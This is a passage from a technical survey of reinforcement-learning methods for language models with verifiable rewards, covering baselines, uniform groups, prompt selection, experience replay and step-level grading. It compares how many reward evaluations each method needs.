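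A sampled baseline is also too high for one group and too low for the next, so its errors tend to average out, whereas a critic can make the same error for many updates. With $\lambda$ at 1, the critic's error adds noise to the gradient without changing its average. With a lower $\lambda$, the critic's later predictions replace part of the real score, and its errors can push the policy in the wrong direction.

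### Single-rollout methods

When each prompt gets a single rollout, the baseline that takes the least compute is the average score of the whole batch, as in REINFORCE++. It needs no critic and no second rollout, but it doesn't account for how hard each prompt is. If the batch average is 0.5 and the policy solves one prompt 90% of the time, the baseline's error raises that prompt's average squared advantage from an unavoidable 0.09 to 0.25.

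Xu and Ding instead store a running estimate $\hat v$ of the policy's success rate on each prompt:

$$A = R - \hat v_{\text{old}}, \qquad \hat v_{\text{new}} = \hat v_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(R - \hat v_{\text{old}}).$$

The step size $\eta$ ranges from about 1/25 to 1/8 and is larger when the policy has changed more since it last attempted the prompt. If the stored estimate is 0.25 and the new rollout succeeds, the advantage is +0.75, and the largest step size raises the estimate to 0.34.

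Xu and Ding tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model that could use a Python interpreter. Their method trained on 2,048 prompts per step with one rollout each, and GRPO on 256 prompts with eight each, so both used 2,048 evaluations per step. On five mathematics competitions, a majority vote over 32 answers was correct for 63.8% of problems with the new method and 60.4% with GRPO. Individual answers were almost equally accurate, at 56.0% and 55.7%. Before training, the new method also needs eight graded rollouts of every prompt to set its first estimates. For a dataset of 14,000 prompts, that is 112,000 evaluations, as many as about 55 training steps use. When Xu and Ding skipped this stage, training was unstable at first and ended with lower accuracy.

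*BASIS* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) requires much more initial grading. It estimates each prompt's success rate from a weighted average of the other scores in the batch. The weights come from a table of success rates that the trainer measures before training. On a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model, one rollout per prompt gave a more accurate baseline than GRPO's eight, and the squared error was 69% lower than with a plain batch average.

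To train a 4-billion-parameter model, BASIS used 76,800 rollouts over 150 steps, while GRPO used 153,600 over 300 steps. BASIS took 8.3 hours, compared with 15.5 for GRPO, and averaged 47.3% accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.1% for GRPO. But the table required 64 graded rollouts for each of 17,398 prompts, or about 1.11 million evaluations. Including these, the first BASIS run used nearly eight times as many evaluations as GRPO.

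Gong and colleagues estimate the effective overhead per experiment at well below 5% of training time, because several runs share the table and generating the rollouts takes only a few hours. That is reasonable for answer matching, where an evaluation takes almost no compute. If each evaluation costs money, saving 76,800 evaluations per run offsets the cost of building the table only after 15 runs. A smaller table with eight rollouts per prompt would still need about 139,000 evaluations, almost as many as the whole GRPO run, and would be much less accurate. The saving during training comes entirely from stopping BASIS at step 150, since both methods grade 512 rollouts per step. When BASIS ran for all 300 steps, it took 16.6 hours, slightly longer than GRPO.

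*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) directly reduces the number of evaluations. It uses the average score of all earlier rollouts as the baseline, and the policy then weights the tokens within a rollout without further grading. With an 8-billion-parameter model and four prompts per step, the method required grading 400 rollouts over 100 steps, compared with 3,200 for GRPO with groups of eight.

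| Task | Speed-up over GRPO | Best score, one rollout | Best score, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1.21 times | 65.7% | 63.1% |
| Code generation | 1.46 times | 38.9% | 40.7% |
| Household tasks in a text simulator | 2.30 times | 62.5% | 65.3% |

The speed-ups are far smaller than the eightfold cut in evaluations, partly because weighting the tokens takes extra computation. If each evaluation took much longer, the speed-ups would be closer to eightfold. GRPO was more accurate on two of the three tasks, but the accuracy comparison is weak because each setting was run only once.

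### Groups with no signal

Group methods waste evaluations when every rollout of a prompt gets the same score. The average then equals each individual score, so every advantage is zero. If the rollouts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the probability of such a uniform group is

$$Z_G(p) = p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

The trainer therefore needs $G / (1 - Z_G(p))$ evaluations on average to get one informative group:

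| Success rate | Uniform groups, G = 8 | Evaluations per informative group, G = 8 | Evaluations per informative group, G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | 8.1 | 16.0 |
| 30% or 70% | 5.8% | 8.5 | 16.1 |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 14.0 | 19.6 |
| 5% or 95% | 66% | 23.8 | 28.6 |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 104 | 108 |

Larger groups are uniform less often, but getting an informative group of 16 still takes more evaluations on average than getting one of eight. The larger group also provides more rollouts to learn from and a more accurate baseline. For very hard prompts, group size makes little difference to the number of evaluations, since a policy that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs about 100 evaluations to produce one success. Xu and Ding calculate that sampling one rollout at a time until there is at least one success and one failure takes $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$ evaluations on average, where $p$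 is the success rate. This is 3 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 10%.

Uniform groups are common. In the GRPO run by Xu and Ding, the share of rollouts in uniform groups rose from about 60% to more than 80% during training. Chen and colleagues recorded 430 uniform groups out of 902, or 48%, in a mathematics run with a 4-billion-parameter model. Most datasets mix easy and hard prompts, so many groups can be uniform even when the average success rate is near 50%. If the policy always solved half of the prompts and never solved the other half, the average would be 50% and every group would be uniform.

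The waste comes from the baseline, since the scores still carry information. If all eight rollouts fail and the stored success rate is 0.25, Xu and Ding's method gives each rollout an advantage of −0.25 before rescaling, while GRPO gives each 0 because it subtracts the group's mean score.

Sometimes a prompt looks too hard only because the response limit is too short. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) divide the token limit by the average number of tokens the model needs to reach a correct solution. When this ratio is far below 1, successes are rare and the number of samples needed grows very quickly. In their experiments, learning was most efficient at ratios between 1.5 and 2. In the mathematics run by Chen and colleagues, about 42% of responses reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, which may account for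 some of the uniform groups. Raising the limit means generating more tokens but could reduce the number of evaluations needed.

### Discarding uniform groups after grading

The simplest remedy is to leave groups with uniform rewards out of the update. This saves update time and doesn't change the direction of the reward gradient, because those groups contributed nothing to it. It doesn't save any evaluations, because grading a group is the only way to find out that its rewards are uniform.

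DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, replaces the discarded groups. It starts with more prompts than it needs and fills the batch with groups that contain both successes and failures. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse*, compared the two methods for batches of 512 prompts. GRPO graded 4,096 rollouts per step, while DAPO drew 1,536 prompts and graded 12,288 rollouts. Using DAPO instead of GRPO raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks only from 42.2% to 42.9% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 26.5% to 27.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

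Some of those evaluations come from drawing a fixed number of extra prompts. If half of all groups are uniform, 1,024 prompts are enough on average to fill a batch of 512, and the 512 groups drawn beyond that use 4,096 evaluations that the update doesn't need. A trainer that draws prompts in smaller portions and stops when the batch is full would avoid many of these.

On a different task, where agents learn to answer questions by searching, *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) found no benefit from DAPO's extra sampling. DAPO used 309,248 new responses and GRPO used 204,800, but DAPO's average accuracy was slightly lower. A larger GRPO batch, with 307,200 responses, also brought no clear improvement. The evidence for DAPO is therefore mixed, and DAPO always needs more evaluations per update than GRPO with the same batch and group sizes.

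### Stopping early on easy prompts

Zhang and colleagues propose AR3PO, which varies the number of responses per prompt. The policy first generates four responses. If at least one is correct, sampling stops. If all four are wrong, the policy generates four more. At a success rate of 50%, this takes 4.25 evaluations per prompt on average, and at 10% it takes 6.6.

| Method, 7-billion-parameter model | Rollouts and evaluations per step | Generation time per step | Average accuracy |
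|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4,096 | about 250 s | 42.2% |
| DAPO | 12,288 | about 500 s | 42.9% |
| AR3PO | about 2,900 | about 200 s | 43.1% |

Zhang and colleagues emphasise that AR3PO samples 4.2 times fewer responses than DAPO. Compared with ordinary GRPO, it samples 29% fewer for this model and 16% fewer for the Llama model. The verifier checks every response, so evaluations fall by the same percentages. AR3PO also puts a stored correct answer into some groups whose new responses are all wrong, so early stopping may not account for all of the accuracy gain.

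Early stopping produces more uniform groups on easy prompts. At a success rate of 90%, the first four responses are all correct 66% of the time, and AR3PO then stops with no signal, while only 43% of GRPO's groups of eight are uniform. AR3PO still needs fewer evaluations per informative group, about 11.6 instead of 14, but that group has only four rollouts, so there is less to learn from. The group size also depends on the scores, so the baseline is no longer independent of the rollout and the gradient is no longer guaranteed to be unbiased.

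The second set of responses cannot start until the grader has scored the first. This delay hardly matters with answer matching. With a test suite that takes minutes, the trainer has to wait for grading in the middle of the step as well as at the end, although it can work on other prompts meanwhile. With human raters, a hard prompt could take two days instead of one. Early stopping is therefore most useful when evaluations are expensive but quick.

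*Train Less, Learn More* (2026), from researchers at UCLA and Amazon, describes a related method called AERO. AERO adapts group sizes and uses a stored estimate of each prompt's success rate to prevent the advantages in a uniform group from all being zero. It matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy with less computation on three Qwen2.5 models.

### Choosing prompts before generation

A trainer that can predict which prompts will give uniform groups saves both the rollouts and the evaluations. The best prompts are those the policy solves about half the time. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection*, prove, under simplifying assumptions and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, that the expected squared size of the gradient is proportional to

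$$p(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{1}{G}\right).$$

By this measure, a prompt with a 10% success rate therefore gives 36% as much signal as one with a 50% success rate. A larger gradient is not always more useful, but the formula and the count of uniform groups lead to the same choice of prompts to avoid.

Predicting difficulty also requires evaluations. Sun and colleagues have the policy attempt 256 reference questions and estimate the difficulty of every other question from its similarity to these. With eight rollouts per question, each round of prediction takes 2,048 evaluations. The trainer can use one round to choose the prompts for several steps, which reduces the number of prediction evaluations per step, but the predictions go out of date as the policy improves. Across six combinations of model and dataset, the method reached GRPO's final accuracy in 23% to 62% less time. These figures include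 the effect of reusing stored rollouts, so they do not isolate the time saved by prompt selection.

The trainer can also use scores from earlier steps to select prompts, which requires no extra evaluations. Xu and Ding choose prompts in proportion to $\sqrt{\hat v(1-\hat v)} + 0.05$, where $\hat v$ is the prompt's estimated success rate. A prompt with an estimated success rate of 50% is then 11 times as likely to be chosen as one that the policy has never solved. Without the added 0.05, the trainer would never retry the unsolved prompts, so it could not detect that the policy had learned to solve them.

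*Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) keeps a list of prompts on which between 25% and 75% of the rollouts succeeded. Up to three quarters of each batch comes from this list, starting with the prompts closest to a 50% success rate. The trainer waits at least 10 steps before reusing a prompt, and reuses each one at most 15 times. The method stores only prompts, not responses, so the policy generates 16 new rollouts for each of 32 prompts and the grader scores all 512. A batch therefore uses as many evaluations as an ordinary one, but fewer of them go to prompts that the policy always fails.

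In tests with Llama and Qwen3 models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, Prompt Replay raised accuracy faster than ordinary training at first, but then accuracy levelled off and ordinary training caught up. Baroian and Berger suspect that they reused the same prompts too often. Prompt Replay could therefore save evaluations in a short run, but these results give no reason to expect better accuracy from a long one. It also shortened training time only when generation was the bottleneck. When they doubled the number of GPUs for generation in one experiment, the time saving disappeared because some of those GPUs were already idle.

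Baroian and Berger also found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did at least as well when trained on the same 32 prompts at every step as when trained on the full dataset of 13,000. Earlier research had shown that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards, so they discarded their tuning experiments on this model. The same problem affects other studies of prompt selection. Sun and colleagues used two Qwen2.5-Math models and one other Qwen2.5 model, and AERO was tested only on Qwen2.5 models. The savings in both studies may be real, but they need to be confirmed on models that do not improve with random rewards.

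## When does reusing stored rollouts save evaluations?

Experience replay saves evaluations when stored rollouts replace some of the new ones in each batch, or when extra training on the stored rollouts lets the policy reach the same quality in fewer steps. The drawbacks are that the trainer does more update work for each new rollout and that some of its data comes from an older policy.

The technique is much older than language models. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, studied its two main settings, which are how much past experience the trainer keeps and how many updates it makes for each new piece of experience. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), the best agents in classical reinforcement learning now often make four or more updates per environment step.

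Most trainers of language models instead discard each rollout after one or a few updates. Yang and colleagues point out that a language model needs only forward passes to produce a rollout, so fresh samples take few resources compared with interaction in an environment. That argument omits grading. If a slow test suite or a person provides the score, each fresh rollout takes substantial time or effort to evaluate, however fast the model generates it.

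### How replay works

A training step with replay has five parts.

1. The policy generates new rollouts and the grader scores them. The trainer stores each rollout with its prompt, its score, the number of the training step, and the probability that the policy gave to each token when it wrote it.
2. The trainer fills a batch with a mixture of new and stored rollouts. It may choose the stored ones at random or favour those that seem most useful.
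3. The current policy reads each stored rollout and computes the probability it would now give to each token. This needs no new text and no evaluation.
4. The trainer weights each token by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, limits the effect of extreme ratios, and updates the policy.
5. The trainer deletes the oldest rollouts, either because the store (usually called a replay buffer) is full or because they have passed an age limit.

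The ratio in the fourth part is the importance weight:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the old policy gave a token in Fibonacci program A a probability of 0.4 and the current policy gives it 0.6. The weight is 1.5, because the current policy would choose that token 1.5 times as often at that point.

Sun and colleagues combine this weight with the clipping rule of PPO and GRPO. For each token, with advantage $A$, the trainer maximises

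$$\min\big(w_t A,\; \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon$ at 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token with a weight of 1.5 is above the limit of 1.2, so it no longer affects the update. But when the advantage is negative, as it is for a failed rollout, a large weight is not clipped, so a stale failure can have a large effect.

A weight for a single token also doesn't account for the text before it having come from the old policy. Multiplying the weights of all tokens in a response corrects for this, but the product can become very large. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole response becomes about 21,000 times more likely. Trainers that use one weight per response therefore cap it.

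### Why stored rollouts go stale

Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons why stored data quickly becomes outdated as a language model trains. A single update to a model with billions of parameters can shift its output distribution substantially, and the probability of a particular token can change drastically after a few updates.

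They measure the loss by the effective sample size, the number of fresh rollouts that would give an equally precise estimate. For $n$ stored rollouts with importance weights $w$,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{n}{1 + \text{Var}(w)} \le n\, e^{-D_{\text{KL}}},$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the new policy's distribution has moved from the old one. At a divergence of 1, a hundred stored rollouts are worth at most 37 fresh ones, and at a divergence of 2, at most 14. Ma and colleagues then assume that the divergence grows steadily with the number of updates, which would make the value of a stored rollout fall exponentially with age. The bound follows from the mathematics, but the steady growth is a rough approximation.

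In group methods, the stored advantage also goes out of date. Program A received an advantage of +0.75 when one attempt in four succeeded. If the policy now succeeds three times in four, a correct program's advantage should be only +0.25. The score of 1 is still right, but the stored advantage is three times what it should be. The importance weight does not correct this, because it accounts only for the change in how likely the policy is to produce the program. Measuring the new success rate with a fresh group would require more evaluations, which reuse is meant to avoid. A running estimate of each prompt's success rate, like the one Xu and Ding keep, could provide an updated baseline from scores that the trainer already has.

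### How often to reuse a rollout

Arnal, Cabannes, Cohen, Kempe and Munos analyse how much reuse is worthwhile in *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay*. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), a technical summary of their paper, sets out the derivation. At each step, the policy generates $R$ new rollouts, the buffer holds the latest $N$, and the trainer draws $B$ of them for the update. Two ratios describe the design:

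- $y = B/R$, the average number of times the trainer uses each rollout
- $x = N/R$, the number of steps a rollout stays in the buffer, called the staleness horizon

If generating a rollout costs $\mu$ times as much as training on one, a step costs $B + \mu R$. The noise in the update is at most

$$\bar\sigma^2(x)\left(\frac{1}{B} + \frac{1}{N} + \frac{\rho}{R}\right).$$

The factor $\bar\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance per sample, which rises as the buffer holds older data. The term with $\rho$ accounts for correlation. The stored rollouts have already influenced the policy that now trains on them, so they provide less independent information than new ones.

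More noise means that training needs more steps. Multiplying the noise by the cost of a step gives the quantity to minimise:

$$\bar\sigma^2(x)\,(\mu + y)\left(\rho + \frac{1}{x} + \frac{1}{y}\right).$$

The best replay ratio is the value of $y$ at which the derivative of this quantity is zero. With $x^*$ for the best horizon, it is

$$y^* = \sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho + 1/x^*}}.$$

The best amount of reuse therefore rises as generation takes more compute relative to training, and falls as correlation gets stronger. When generation takes 80% of the compute and training takes 20%, $\mu$ is 4. If $\rho + 1/x$ is 0.25, for example with $\rho = 0.15$ and a horizon of 10 steps, the best ratio is 4. With the same $\rho$ and horizon, the best ratio is 8 when $\mu$ is 16.

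The formula also implies how much work is needed to reach a given quality. The table holds $\rho + 1/x$ at 0.25 and counts training on one rollout as one unit of work.

| Uses per rollout | New rollouts needed (relative) | Rollouts trained on (relative) | Total cost, μ = 4 | Total cost, μ = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 21.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 3.00 | 4.50 | 9.00 |

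Using each rollout four times requires 60% fewer new rollouts, but the trainer processes 60% more data in total. Using each one eight times saves a little more generation but requires much more training, so it saves money overall only at the higher price.

Arnal and colleagues count only generation in $\mu$. The cost of evaluation fits into the formula in the same way, since every new rollout needs one evaluation and a reused one needs none:

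$$\mu_{\text{total}} = \frac{\text{generation price} + \text{evaluation price}}{\text{price of training on one rollout}}.$$

This extension is an inference from their formula, not one of their results. If generation takes 4 units and an evaluation takes 12, $\mu_{\text{total}}$ is 16 and the best ratio rises from 4 to 8. The number of evaluations then falls by only another quarter, from 0.50 to 0.375 in the table. It cannot fall below 0.25 in this example, however often the trainer reuses its data, because reuse adds no independent information.

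With human ratings, the extended formula gives a much higher reuse ratio than any of the experiments below used. If a rating costs 400 times as much as training on a rollout, the best ratio is about 40. The analysis assumes a smooth objective, very small learning rates and a bias proportional to how far the parameters have moved. Training on the same rollouts 40 times would make all of these assumptions less plausible, so the advice to reuse rollouts more when ratings are expensive is more reliable than the figure of 40.

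### Experiments that replaced new rollouts

Arnal and colleagues tested replay by training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Some GPUs continuously added new rollouts to a buffer, while others trained on random samples from it. With a well-chosen buffer, the model reached the same accuracy with up to about 40% less compute.

One comparison used six GPU workers for generation and two for training without replay, and five and three with replay. If the first split kept all workers busy, generation took three times as much GPU time as training. The second split then produced about 44% fewer new rollouts per update, so the trainer used each one about 1.8 times on average. Each new rollout needs one score, so evaluations per update would also fall by about 44%.

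Progress per update was slightly slower with replay, and larger buffers slowed it further but made training more stable. The policy's answers also stayed more varied. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in several attempts improved more than its single-attempt accuracy.

A student project at Stanford University counted verifier calls while training Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Ordinary RLOO, with 128 prompts per step and eight responses to each, used 102,400 calls over 100 steps. The number fell to 51,700 when stored groups made up half of each batch, and to 35,100 when they made up two thirds.

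The average test reward was 0.622 without replay. Nine settings with half the batch replayed scored between 0.590 and 0.661, and three settings with two thirds replayed scored between 0.592 and 0.629. Each setting was trained once and tested on only 50 prompts, so the differences between settings may be due to chance. Still, halving the evaluations did no obvious harm on this small task. Replay reduced the variety of answers, unlike in the MATH experiments.

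Tian and colleagues use replay in ReFlow mainly to keep training GPUs busy while slow rollouts finish. They replay at most half of each batch, using only rollouts from the current policy and the version just before it, and give each replayed rollout half the usual weight. In a batch that is half replayed, the replayed rollouts therefore contribute about one third of the update.

ReFlow processed up to 2.06 times as many training tokens per second as the systems it was compared with, using Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. This figure overstates the effect of replay because it counts a token again whenever the trainer reuses it and includes gains from better scheduling. The reward curves, which are more informative, show that the models reached similar rewards in less time. Under ReFlow's rules, evaluations per batch can fall by at most half, and by less when enough new rollouts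 are available.

Sun and colleagues likewise generate only part of each batch and fill the rest from a buffer. They store only groups that contain both successes and failures, so the trainer does not replay groups that give no learning signal.

Several of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models, some of which tend to improve even with random rewards. If a model's improvement hardly depends on reward evaluations, cutting them will look harmless. ReFlow's results on Qwen3 are some reassurance, but a better test would use a task where poor rewards clearly hurt performance.

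### Experiments that added stored rollouts

Many replay methods add old rollouts to the usual number of new ones, so they save no evaluations per step. They save evaluations overall only if training can stop earlier, or if reaching the same accuracy would otherwise have required more new rollouts.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, add one stored rollout for every two new ones that carry a learning signal. They favour rollouts with large advantages, positive or negative. In a group of eight with one success, the success has an advantage seven times as large in magnitude as that of each failure, and their sampling rule makes it about 2.6 times as likely to be reused. They discard stored rollouts older than 10 steps.

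On five mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 0.61 percentage points for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 0.60 points at 1.7 billion and 1.66 points at 4 billion. The largest gain is the least certain because the three runs behind it varied by more than the gain. A single run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed no improvement.

Yoo and colleagues also compared the 4-billion-parameter models at equal numbers of training tokens. The model with replay had trained on 86% as many prompts but was 0.75 points more accurate on four competition benchmarks. This suggests that replay saves a modest number of evaluations but requires more training on each prompt's rollouts.

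After each update on new rollouts, Ma and colleagues' trainer makes two more on stored ones. It favours rollouts whose rewards are far from zero, but multiplies this preference by $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the rollout's age in steps and $\tau$ sets how quickly the preference fades. The best success rate rose from 50.8% to 74.2% on a task where a 7-billion-parameter model answers questions by searching, and from 20.5% to 24.2% on competition mathematics. The extra updates may account for part of these gains, since ordinary training made only one update per batch.

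The benefit of replay disappeared on easy tasks. A model that already solved more than 93% of a set of school math problems reached about 97% with or without replay. In a simple navigation game, ordinary training found the best route fastest, and replay made learning temporarily less stable.

*ExGRPO* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces a few new rollouts with stored ones, which saves only about 6% of evaluations. Half the questions in each batch come from a buffer of partly solved problems. For each of these, the policy generates seven new responses and the trainer adds one stored success. The other questions get eight new responses, so the average is 7.5 evaluations per question instead of 8.

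The gains in accuracy are larger. Averaged over five models, ExGRPO beat ordinary training by 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 points on other reasoning tests. It also let Llama-3.1 8B learn from data on which ordinary training collapsed, because it could reuse early successes after the policy had stopped producing them. A developer who pays per evaluation can therefore use ExGRPO to get higher accuracy from nearly the same grading budget.

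*RLEP* (2025) requires more grading. It trains a policy in an ordinary run, has that policy attempt the problems again, and stores the verified successes. A second training run then adds some of these successes to each group of new rollouts. The second run still scores every new response, in addition to the grading already done in the first run and the collection stage.

*Buffer Matters* (2026) returns to previously difficult problems and reuses good stored samples. It improved on GRPO by 12.5% on average across mathematics, planning and visual reasoning. New attempts at old problems still need new scores. The same applies to *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026), which replays problems rather than rollouts.

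The following table compares the main experiments on a common scale, assuming that all batches in the experiment by Ma and colleagues were the same size.

| Experiment | Rollouts trained on per new evaluation | Change in new evaluations per step or update |
|---|---|---|
| Arnal and colleagues | about 1.8 | about 44% fewer |
| Stanford project, half replayed | 2 | about 50% fewer |
| Stanford project, two thirds replayed | 3 | about 66% fewer |
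| Tian and colleagues | up to 2 | up to 50% fewer |
| Zhan and colleagues | 1.07 | 6% fewer |
| Yoo and colleagues | about 1.5 | none |
| Ma and colleagues | 3 | none |

### Too much old data

Replaying carelessly chosen rollouts often makes training worse. Tian and colleagues found that reusing a fixed share of the previous step's samples slowed learning and lowered the final reward of a 4-billion-parameter model. Yoo and colleagues drew whole batches from a common pool of new and old rollouts. At 4 billion parameters, their final accuracy was 0.83 points below GRPO's when selection was random, and 1.82 points below when it favoured groups with mixed results.

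Arnal and colleagues also draw from a common pool, but they report savings. These losses are compatible with that result because Yoo and colleagues compared methods after equal numbers of steps and generated as many new rollouts as before. Their comparison therefore shows the loss per step but not the savings from generating fewer rollouts, which could have offset it.

Tian and colleagues offer a simple account of why a small share of old data can help and a large one can hurt. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the update that comes from replay, $v_F$ and $v_R$ the noise in the new and replayed parts, and $\Delta$ the largest bias from old data. If the errors in the two parts are uncorrelated and the new data are unbiased, the expected squared error of the update is at most

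$$(1-\alpha)^2 v_F + \alpha^2\,(v_R + \Delta^2).$$

Suppose $v_F$, $v_R$ and $\Delta^2$ all equal 1. Without replay, the bound is 1. It falls to its minimum of 0.67 at a replay share of one third and returns to 1 at two thirds. The calculation keeps the amount of new data fixed, so it applies most directly to methods that add stored rollouts to the new ones. Replacing new rollouts with stored ones also makes the contribution from new data noisier.

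Zhan and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Their method worked best when half the questions came from the buffer, but when three quarters did, it was less accurate than ordinary training.

Age limits are harder to carry over from one project to another, because the right limit depends on how fast the policy changes. In tests at 1.7 billion parameters, Yoo and colleagues got an average accuracy of 16.6% with a limit of 10 steps, 15.3% with a limit of 60, and 15.8% without replay. Ma and colleagues used a far slower decay, with $\tau$ at 500 steps, in a box-pushing puzzle. Raising $\tau$ to 1,500 made the policy fail completely, but in another game 1,000 worked better than 500.

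When Ma and colleagues removed the age decay, results were worse than with ordinary training on all seven main tasks. On the search task, success fell to 33.6%. Training kept reusing old rollouts with large rewards long after they had stopped being useful.

The cap on importance weights can also decide whether replay works. In the Stanford project, when 60% of the groups in a batch were replayed, the average reward was 0.510 if a stored response could count up to 10 times as much as a new one. With a maximum weight of 1, the reward was 0.619. At a lower replay ratio the looser cap did slightly better, so a strict cap seems most useful when old data make up most of the batch. Arnal and colleagues got promising early results from two other remedies, favouring correct rollouts in the buffer and using a training loss that avoids importance weights.

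Reuse also repeats the grader's mistakes. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning. Zhan and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which the policy learns from such rollouts repeatedly and the error spreads. In one case, their policy began to insert invalid code blocks into its mathematics solutions, and they traced the problem to stored rollouts. To reduce the effect, they choose the stored success about which the current policy is least uncertain, and they start replay only after the policy solves more than 35% of a batch. These measures require no further grading, but they cannot establish whether a particular solution is sound. If the trainer plans to use a score several times, checking it a second time may be worthwhile.

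### When a stored reward expires

A stored score becomes outdated when developers retrain the reward model, change a rubric or correct a test. Importance weights cannot fix this because they correct only for changes in the policy.

NVIDIA's *Reverify Rollouts* documents a tool that regrades stored rollouts after a developer changes a scoring threshold, a grading mode or a judge's instructions. The policy generates nothing new, but a grading model has to read every response again. The developer must have stored the grader's other inputs, such as the expected answer, along with each response.

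Some rollouts cannot be graded again from a saved transcript. A verifier may depend on session state that no longer exists, such as the files an agent left in its sandbox. Grading the transcript alone could then give a wrong score without any error message. By default, NVIDIA's tool runs only if the verifier's developers have marked the verifier as safe for this use.

The number of new evaluations needed depends on the extent of the change. If a developer adds a fourth test to the Fibonacci task under the all-or-nothing rule, the new test can only turn passes into failures. The trainer therefore needs to check only program A, the only one that passed, and can leave the other three at 0. If the developer removes a faulty test, only the programs that failed need another run. In both cases, the trainer then recalculates the advantages of the whole group, because the average may have changed.

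Retraining a reward model can change every score. Mixing scores from the old and new versions is risky even if both versions are reasonable, because a difference between the versions would look like a difference between the responses. If the developers retrain the reward model every five steps, a buffer that covers ten steps always contains outdated scores, unless the trainer rescores or deletes the older responses.

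The cost of regrading stored rollouts depends on the grader and the size of the buffer. In the 4-billion-parameter runs by Yoo and colleagues, the buffer held about 10,000 rollouts. Regrading them all would cost about $130 at the 1.3 cents per judge call estimated earlier, or $10,000 to $100,000 at $1 to $10 per human rating.

Deleting old rollouts can be better than grading them again, even when evaluations are expensive. Regrading saves only the work of generating a new rollout, and the new one would match the current policy. In the Dockerless runs, the coding agent needed 38 minutes per rollout and grading took at most three minutes, so regrading old patches would save most of the time. When a specialist has to read a short answer, generating the answer takes almost no time by comparison, so it is better to have the specialist grade a new one.

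## When is it worth paying to grade re-run steps?

A stored rollout can be reused in several updates, but it has only one score, so an ordinary update penalises program C's correct opening lines along with its faulty loop. An update can also reinforce a harmful edit if the coding agent later notices the problem, undoes the edit and passes the tests.

A trainer can tell such steps apart by branching from a midpoint and grading the new ending. A branch takes less generation than a fresh rollout but still needs a full evaluation. Branching is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when generation takes many resources and grading takes few, and when the trainer branches at steps that affected the outcome.

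### Grading continuations from every step

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, applied this idea to mathematics. Their method keeps PPO's update but replaces the critic with graded continuations. To estimate the value of a midpoint $s_t$, the policy writes $K$ continuations $\eta_1,\dots,\eta_K$ from it, and the trainer averages their scores:

$$\hat V(s_t) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k).$$

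The advantage of a reasoning step is the change in value from its beginning to its end, $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$. By default, each value is estimated from nine continuations. If five of the nine succeed from just before program C's loop and none succeed from just after it, the loop gets an advantage of −0.56. If later continuations also fail, the remaining lines get 0.

The continuations only measure values, and the policy does not train on them. The estimate is correct on average for any $K$ but noisy. At a success rate of 50%, nine continuations give a standard error of 0.17 for the value at one midpoint and 0.24 for the difference between two. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most reasoning steps hardly change the chance of success, which means many of the measured advantages must be mostly noise.

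The critic's estimates were less accurate, however. Kazemnejad and colleagues used 256 continuations per midpoint to estimate the true value. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the critic came within 0.05 of that value at most 65% of the time, compared with 70% to 90% for VinePPO. When the critic had to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training run.

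Each VinePPO training step took up to twice as long as a PPO step for the 7-billion-parameter model, and up to five times as long for the 1.1-billion-parameter model. But VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time on the larger model, and in 9 times fewer steps and 3 times less time on the smaller one. In tests on the smaller model, nine continuations gave higher accuracy than one or three, and reached a given accuracy sooner.

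VinePPO compares much less favourably with PPO on the number of evaluations. For a solution with ten reasoning steps, it has ten starting points to value, which takes 90 evaluations in addition to the solution's own score. PPO needs only that score. Even though VinePPO needs fewer training steps, it would need about 10 times as many evaluations as PPO for the small model and about 32 times as many for the large one. The extra evaluations hardly matter when a rule compares the final answer with a stored one, but they would be prohibitive with a slow test suite.

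### Branching at fewer points

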